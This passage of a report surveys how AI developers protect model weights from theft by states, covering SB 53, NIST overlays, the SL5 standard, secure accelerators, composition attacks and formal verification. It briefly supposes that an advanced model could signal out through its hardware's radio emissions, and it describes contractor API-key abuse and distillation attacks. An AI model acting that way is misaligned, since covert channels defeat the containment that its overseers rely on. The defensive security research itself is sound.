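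SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so this provision does not require a developer to report a theft it discovers before anyone has misused the model.

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but US federal agencies must draw on its SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. An *overlay* selects and adapts controls from the catalogue for a particular kind of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI, covering generative models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. It was still drafting them in early 2026. The catalogue includes controls for least privilege, verifying a machine's start-up and protecting its firmware, so the overlays could give developers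 a checklist for much of zero trust and firmware protection.

| | Binding? | Status in 2026 | Zero trust | Hardware roots of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but supports compliance with a binding law | In use; Commission's enforcement powers from August | Named as an example | Names TPMs, and attested hardware if feasible |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | In force since January | Not named | Not named |
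| NIST's AI overlays | No, for private companies | In development | Related controls in the catalogue | Related controls in the catalogue |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes stronger legislation, calling for risk assessments, testing and audits, limits on the pace of development, and independent evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. These evaluators could check whether the security measures in a company's published framework exist. The current rules largely rely on the company's word for this.

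### The delayed training run

In the same essay, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Pretraining* is the first and longest stage of training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the decision the same day. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the main reasons were to improve the security around the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. He says no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay, and calls six weeks very substantial in a field where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

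Security has to be ready before training starts, because the cluster begins saving checkpoints within hours. A developer that hardens its systems midway through a run can't be sure that nobody has already copied an early version of the model or planted a way back in. It is therefore sensible to delay training until the security work is done.

The announcement is also rare public evidence that a developer delayed a model because of a security shortfall. The decision was voluntary, though, and Anthropic hasn't published the standard it means to reach by January. Its roadmap targets July 2027 for most of its planned security improvements, including new goals for data centres and hardware platforms, so training could begin about six months before that work is due. Anthropic also reported that it had focused its experiments with isolated networks on how much they would reduce productivity, and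 had left the corresponding physical security for later.

### Known thefts since 2025

No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its private weights since the start of 2025. The closest incidents involved access to models rather than copying of their weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one case, citing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. The access remained open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026 and the company contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or reached the company's core networks.

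A key that worked only on the contractors' own devices and only for their assigned models would have been much less useful to them. The warning came from outside, which also suggests that monitoring of the contractors' platforms was weaker than monitoring of the systems that hold weights.

The largest reported losses came through customer access. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned that six AI companies based in China had run large campaigns of *distillation*, training their own models on the answers of other companies' models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as the targets. Like encryption and attestation, a limit on total outgoing traffic doesn't prevent distillation, because the answers look like normal customer traffic. Developers have to look for coordinated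 accounts and restrict how much each customer can collect.

The lack of confirmed weight thefts is only weak evidence that the defences work. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret while using the model, and a developer that discovered a theft might not disclose it.

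## What would it take to protect model weights from the most capable states?

Protecting model weights from the most capable states would take an isolated network in guarded and shielded buildings, accelerators with security features that current products lack, and staff vetting that companies may be unable to do without government help. No developer is known to have built such a system. The most detailed plan is version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard, published in March 2026 by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists.

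### The assumed attacker and the deadline

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker from OC5, RAND's strongest class, who has about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. This attacker can use access that a state has built up over decades and run several operations at once. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes hackers probing the network while recruiters approach staff, a logistics team tampers with equipment, and specialists study the building's power use and radio emissions.

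The design is mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from using its best model for its own research than from selling access to it. The whole design depends on this expectation, because a model used only inside the company doesn't need an internet connection.

The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes. Developers could need SL5 before it is ready. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously.

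The standard is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls. Many controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, control IA-3 requires an organisation to authenticate chosen devices before they connect, and the overlay fills in the blank with AI accelerators that handle protected weights. A company that already uses the catalogue can see what SL5 would add. Later versions will cover the remaining controls, building on the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

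### The layers of the design

The outermost layer is an *air gap*, meaning the SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. The SL5 network contains *weight enclaves*, smaller isolated networks for systems that read the weights directly. These systems train, fine-tune and run the model, or study its internal workings. Researchers elsewhere on the SL5 network can send requests to a model but cannot open its files.

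Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may program interactively inside it. This is awkward for automated research, because a model that designs experiments produces far more code than people can review. Thiergart and colleagues propose running those experiments in confined machines outside the enclaves, so that the least predictable code never runs on a machine that holds the weights.

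A hardware device limits how fast data can leave each enclave. Because an attacker may have years to spend, the limit has to be very low. For the theft of a single terabyte to take two years, it would have to be about 16 kilobytes, or roughly 4,000 tokens of text, per second. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a limit. To stay within one, they suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results before they leave, or sending out only a plan for a less capable model to carry out. They acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave.

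The SL5 network may connect several sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco. All traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic. Using two suppliers helps less if both use the same chip or cryptographic library. The connection also fails if either device fails, and the task force hasn't decided how to provide backups.

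All equipment on the network sits in *Red Zones*, rooms built to the US government's rules for handling intelligence secrets. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that can reveal what it is processing, so the rooms are shielded, as are the individual racks that process protected models. The rack shielding must reduce signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The shielding blocks eavesdroppers. It also guards against the possibility, raised by Thiergart and colleagues, that an advanced model could send messages out by varying its hardware's emissions.

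The people closest to the weights are a small group of vetted custodians. The standard grades every job from SenL-1 to SenL-5, and only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and at least one custodian must take part in approving any operation on the weights. Candidates fill in a form modelled on the government's background questionnaire, but the company can check their answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. The company repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest grade and every 13 months for the highest.

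### Training across several sites

The limit on outgoing data makes it hard to train one model in several places. Each weight enclave must be in a single building, and enclaves may not connect directly to one another. If a transfer is too large for the limit, staff must carry the data on encrypted disks.

In a common form of distributed training, each site has a copy of the model and processes different data. The sites then combine their *gradients*, the numbers that show how to adjust each weight. For a model with a trillion weights and two bytes per gradient, each site must send two terabytes per exchange. Even at one megabyte per second, that would take 23 days.

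Carrying disks between sites once a day would be faster, but the sites would still combine their work far less often than in normal training. In a 90-day run with a step every 20 seconds, sites with a fast connection could combine gradients after each of about 389,000 steps. With daily deliveries, they could combine their work only 90 times, after training separately for 4,320 steps each time. Their copies of the model would diverge between deliveries, and combining them might produce a worse model than continuous exchange would.

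Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, using daily deliveries for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores. This kind of training may suit daily deliveries better because each site can spend much of its time generating attempts. They acknowledge that training across sites may otherwise be infeasible, and ask whether several encryption devices in series could make a long-distance link safe enough. Unless someone finds a solution, a developer that wants SL5 may have to fit its largest training runs into one building.

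### What the accelerators would have to do

Guards and an air gap don't protect the weights from a compromised server inside the enclave, so Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators that stay secure even when their host is compromised. Data reach the accelerator encrypted, are decrypted only inside it, and leave encrypted. The accelerator must cut off the host's access to a region of memory before decrypting anything there, and finish encrypting the results before restoring access.

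| Requirement | What the accelerator must do | NVIDIA Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in root of trust | Keep an identity key where the host can't read it, and sign measurements of its own start-up | Has a hardware identity and signs reports |
| Memory isolation controlled by the device | Keep the host out of sensitive memory, whatever the host's privileges | Depends on the CPU's TEE |
| Encrypted links | Authenticate other accelerators directly and encrypt all data sent to them | Encrypts links among up to eight GPUs |
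| Tamper protection | Detect physical attacks on its processing cores and memory, and perhaps erase its secrets | Threat model excludes physical attacks |
| Execution integrity | Run only signed code, including the individual operations in a workload | Depends on the CPU's TEE |

Blackwell's dependence on the CPU is a serious weakness because researchers have extracted CPU attestation keys with cheap equipment. If a key broker could encrypt the model key for the accelerator itself, a forged report from the CPU would no longer be enough to obtain the weights.

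A developer can't add these features to chips it already owns. Manufacturers have to include them before a design goes to the factory, so a developer that wants them by 2028 has to negotiate years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question. They also want developers to test a sample of each delivery, for example by checking that the chips reject unsigned firmware. Because a sample could easily miss a few chips that an attacker had altered, the standard also requires protection against tampering during design and manufacture.

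### Composition attacks

An accelerator that runs only approved operations can still leak weights if a hostile host chooses the order of those operations. Thiergart and colleagues call this a *composition attack*. Suppose an accelerator is allowed to multiply an input by one layer of the model and to send a result to the host. Normal use requires both operations, because the accelerator multiplies by every layer in turn and then sends out only the final answer. A host that could request the result after the first layer might choose inputs that reveal that layer's weights a few at a time. Checking the signature on each operation wouldn't detect the attack, because every signature would be valid.

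One defence is for the accelerator's firmware to enforce an approved sequence of operations, as the Ascend-CC prototype does. The other is to combine many operations into one larger program (a *fused kernel*), so the host can't interrupt between them, and verify that the program releases only the intended result. Developers could do this without waiting for new chips, but they would have to write and verify a new kernel whenever the model's design changed. Reviewers would also have to check that the kernels don't leak when a host combines them.

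Both defences suit a finished model that repeatedly answers the same kind of request. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether either is practical for training or for research into a model's internal workings. Training code changes constantly, and the researchers need intermediate results that a fused kernel hides.

### The secure weight module

A more radical proposal is a device that can do almost nothing except run the model. The July 2026 priority list by Gekker and colleagues includes a *secure weight module*, a tamper-resistant unit that would store the weights and do all the computation on them. It would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, and would accept only a few fixed commands. In today's confidential computing systems, by contrast, a flaw in any of dozens of components may expose the weights.

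Inside the module, the weights would sit in memory that can be written only once. A separate area would hold inputs, intermediate values and answers, and the fixed connections to it couldn't carry weights. An independent monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations and raise a fault if it didn't. An enclosure that responds to tampering would surround all of it.

The closest existing product is the hardware security module that banks use for their keys, but its circuits are fairly simple, and this device would need the computing power of a full GPU. Gekker and colleagues set a target of losing less than 10% of performance. They cite estimates that tamper resistance capable of withstanding a state would take 18 months to four years, and they expect the complete module to take several years.

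Cryptographers also understand much better what a key-holding device reveals through its answers. In AI Frontiers, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report on weight security, points out that a device can use a cryptographic key 100 million times without revealing it. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a model. The module could return less detailed answers, add a little random noise or look for suspicious patterns of queries, but someone who collected enough answers might still be able to train an imitation of the model.

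A module with write-once memory and inference-only circuits also couldn't train the model, so the weights would still need an enclave until training ended. Because the module would be designed for transformers, the currently dominant type of model, a change in model design could make it obsolete before or soon after it reached production. It looks most useful for a valuable finished model that has to run in a place its developer doesn't fully control.

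### Whether formal verification can shrink the problem

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets a precise specification for every case the proof covers. It could be especially useful against composition attacks, because a proof can cover all possible sequences of commands at once. If a module accepted 50 commands, there would be about 10^17 possible sequences of ten, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 3,100 years.

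Formal verification has traditionally been too expensive for most software. Researchers needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Developers don't have to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a separate, much simpler program checks each step.

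Cheaper AI-written proofs make a small trusted computing base easier to achieve. A developer could reasonably aim to verify the key broker, the gateway at the edge of an enclave, and the code that starts an accelerator. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a US research programme to make formal verification of AI systems usable by organisations without specialists in it, and AI-written proofs partly meet that goal.

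The proofs so far establish narrower properties than an enclave would need. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A program without memory errors can still send the weights to an attacker. To rule that out, someone has to define exactly what may leave the enclave, and people have to review that definition even if a model writes the proof.

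A proof about software doesn't cover the physical chip that runs it, which someone may have altered at the factory. Nor does it cover radio emissions or the time an operation takes, unless the specification includes them. Gekker and colleagues think that verifying a commodity processor with billions of transistors is probably impractical, but that verifying a simple accelerator with few instructions is more feasible. Making proofs easier to produce therefore strengthens the case for simple hardware, because its main advantage is that it is easier to verify.

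### Air gaps and zero trust

An air gap creates the kind of perimeter that zero trust was meant to replace, but the two conflict only if the developer trusts everything inside the gap. In Thiergart and colleagues' design, accelerators inside an enclave must prove their identity to one another before exchanging data, every program needs a signature, and no custodian can act on the weights alone. The design also limits outgoing data in case an attacker has already got into the enclave and defeated the other controls.

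The air gap therefore adds to zero trust by removing most routes an outsider could use to send commands or receive stolen data. Some remain because people still bring in software, data and replacement parts. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, could spread on USB drives and sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems weren't connected to the internet. Zero trust checks inside the air-gapped network limit what such malware could do once it gets in.

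Isolation makes some zero trust checks harder. Revocations and warnings about new attacks reach a disconnected site only when staff bring them in, and an attacker who knew the schedule could exploit the delay. For model weights this risk seems acceptable, because an attacker who gets past an outdated check still has to get the data out.

The larger drawback is that the public can't use a model that runs only behind an air gap. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether developers could continue offering inference at SL5. A company that sold access to its best model would need a copy outside the gap, where RAND saw no feasible way to protect it from the most capable attackers. SL5 therefore protects models that a company keeps for internal use or hasn't yet released.

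### Money and research speed

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. That figure covers construction of the facilities, so it doesn't show security's share of the cost. He would start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. These could test the technology and, in an emergency, protect a model whose importance became clear only after training.

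Slower research may be harder for companies to accept. Thiergart warned that separating information as strictly as secret government programmes normally do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that their engineers wouldn't want to move to a remote site. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers asked to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

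Nevo replied that SL5 wouldn't put a whole company in a sealed building, because most staff don't need to read the full weights of the leading model. The 2026 standard only partly supports this claim. Its weight enclaves confine the strictest software rules to a small part of the network. But anyone who uses the wider SL5 network must work in a Red Zone and either reach SenL-5 or have a constant escort. Unless a later version relaxes these rules, they will affect many researchers who never access the weights.

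Nevo's other reply is that a country can develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them. This is a strong argument for the early work, since better chips and tested building designs don't slow anyone's research. It is weaker once a company has to start using the tools, because its rivals may be close behind by then, and it may lose its lead if it is the only one to accept the restrictions.

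### Whether a private company can withstand a state

Leading developers are far from SL5. Mehta (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said neither was fully at SL3. Mehta doesn't explain how the assessors reached their ratings, but Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its measures were insufficient against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

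Nevo argues that companies won't close the gap alone because they bear only part of the harm. If a foreign state planted a hidden weakness in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits wouldn't fall in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security is also at a disadvantage against rivals that don't. He proposes a programme led by the White House, with government-owned data centres that companies would help to run, much as contractors run the US national laboratories. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) also calls the security of leading AI companies a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

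Governments have security resources that companies can't buy. The NSA certifies stronger encryption devices for government agencies and their contractors, and intelligence agencies know which states are trying to recruit whom. Only a government can give staff a formal security clearance. But clearances can take months or years, and according to AI Frontiers, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China by some measures. Gekker and colleagues suggest a faster alternative, in which the government checks selected risks, such as links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance.

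Government help also matters for testing. Gekker and colleagues say no commercial service can fully simulate the most capable states. To compensate, they recommend giving testers insider passwords, physical access and full knowledge of the system. Nevo wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems by attacking them every quarter. Some of Gekker's co-authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, but admitting that commercial testing falls short goes against the company's interest.

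Government involvement wouldn't guarantee success. The NSA lost a large collection of secrets to one insider, Edward Snowden, and only afterwards required two people to approve its riskiest operations. Even a defence that a determined state could eventually beat may be worth having if it forces that state to spend years and risk its best agents, and keeps everyone else out.

### Secrets in people's heads

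A state that couldn't copy the weights might instead learn how to train a similar model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain algorithmic know-how. The experts they consulted rated approaches that go through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. For example, an employee might unintentionally reveal an idea at a conference or over dinner.

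The main way to protect know-how is *compartmentalisation*, dividing the work so that few people know a complete method. At the top two levels, this could involve isolated offices, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for know-how than for weights, because ideas spread through ordinary conversation. They also allow a company to choose different levels for the two, such as the fourth for weights and the second for know-how.

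That choice makes sense against a thief who lacks the means to follow a training recipe, but a leading state may have them. If it steals the recipe, SL5 protection for the weights may delay it only until it trains its own model. The delay could still matter when the leading companies are a few months apart. Protecting the weights also protects some of the know-how, because a stolen model can reveal techniques its developer used.

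Thiergart gives another reason to secure a model even if a rival has one just as good. Once AI systems do most AI research, a state could gain more by sabotaging a competitor's model than by copying it, and a subtle change might waste months of work before anyone noticed. The isolated network, signed code and hardware checks would make such sabotage harder.
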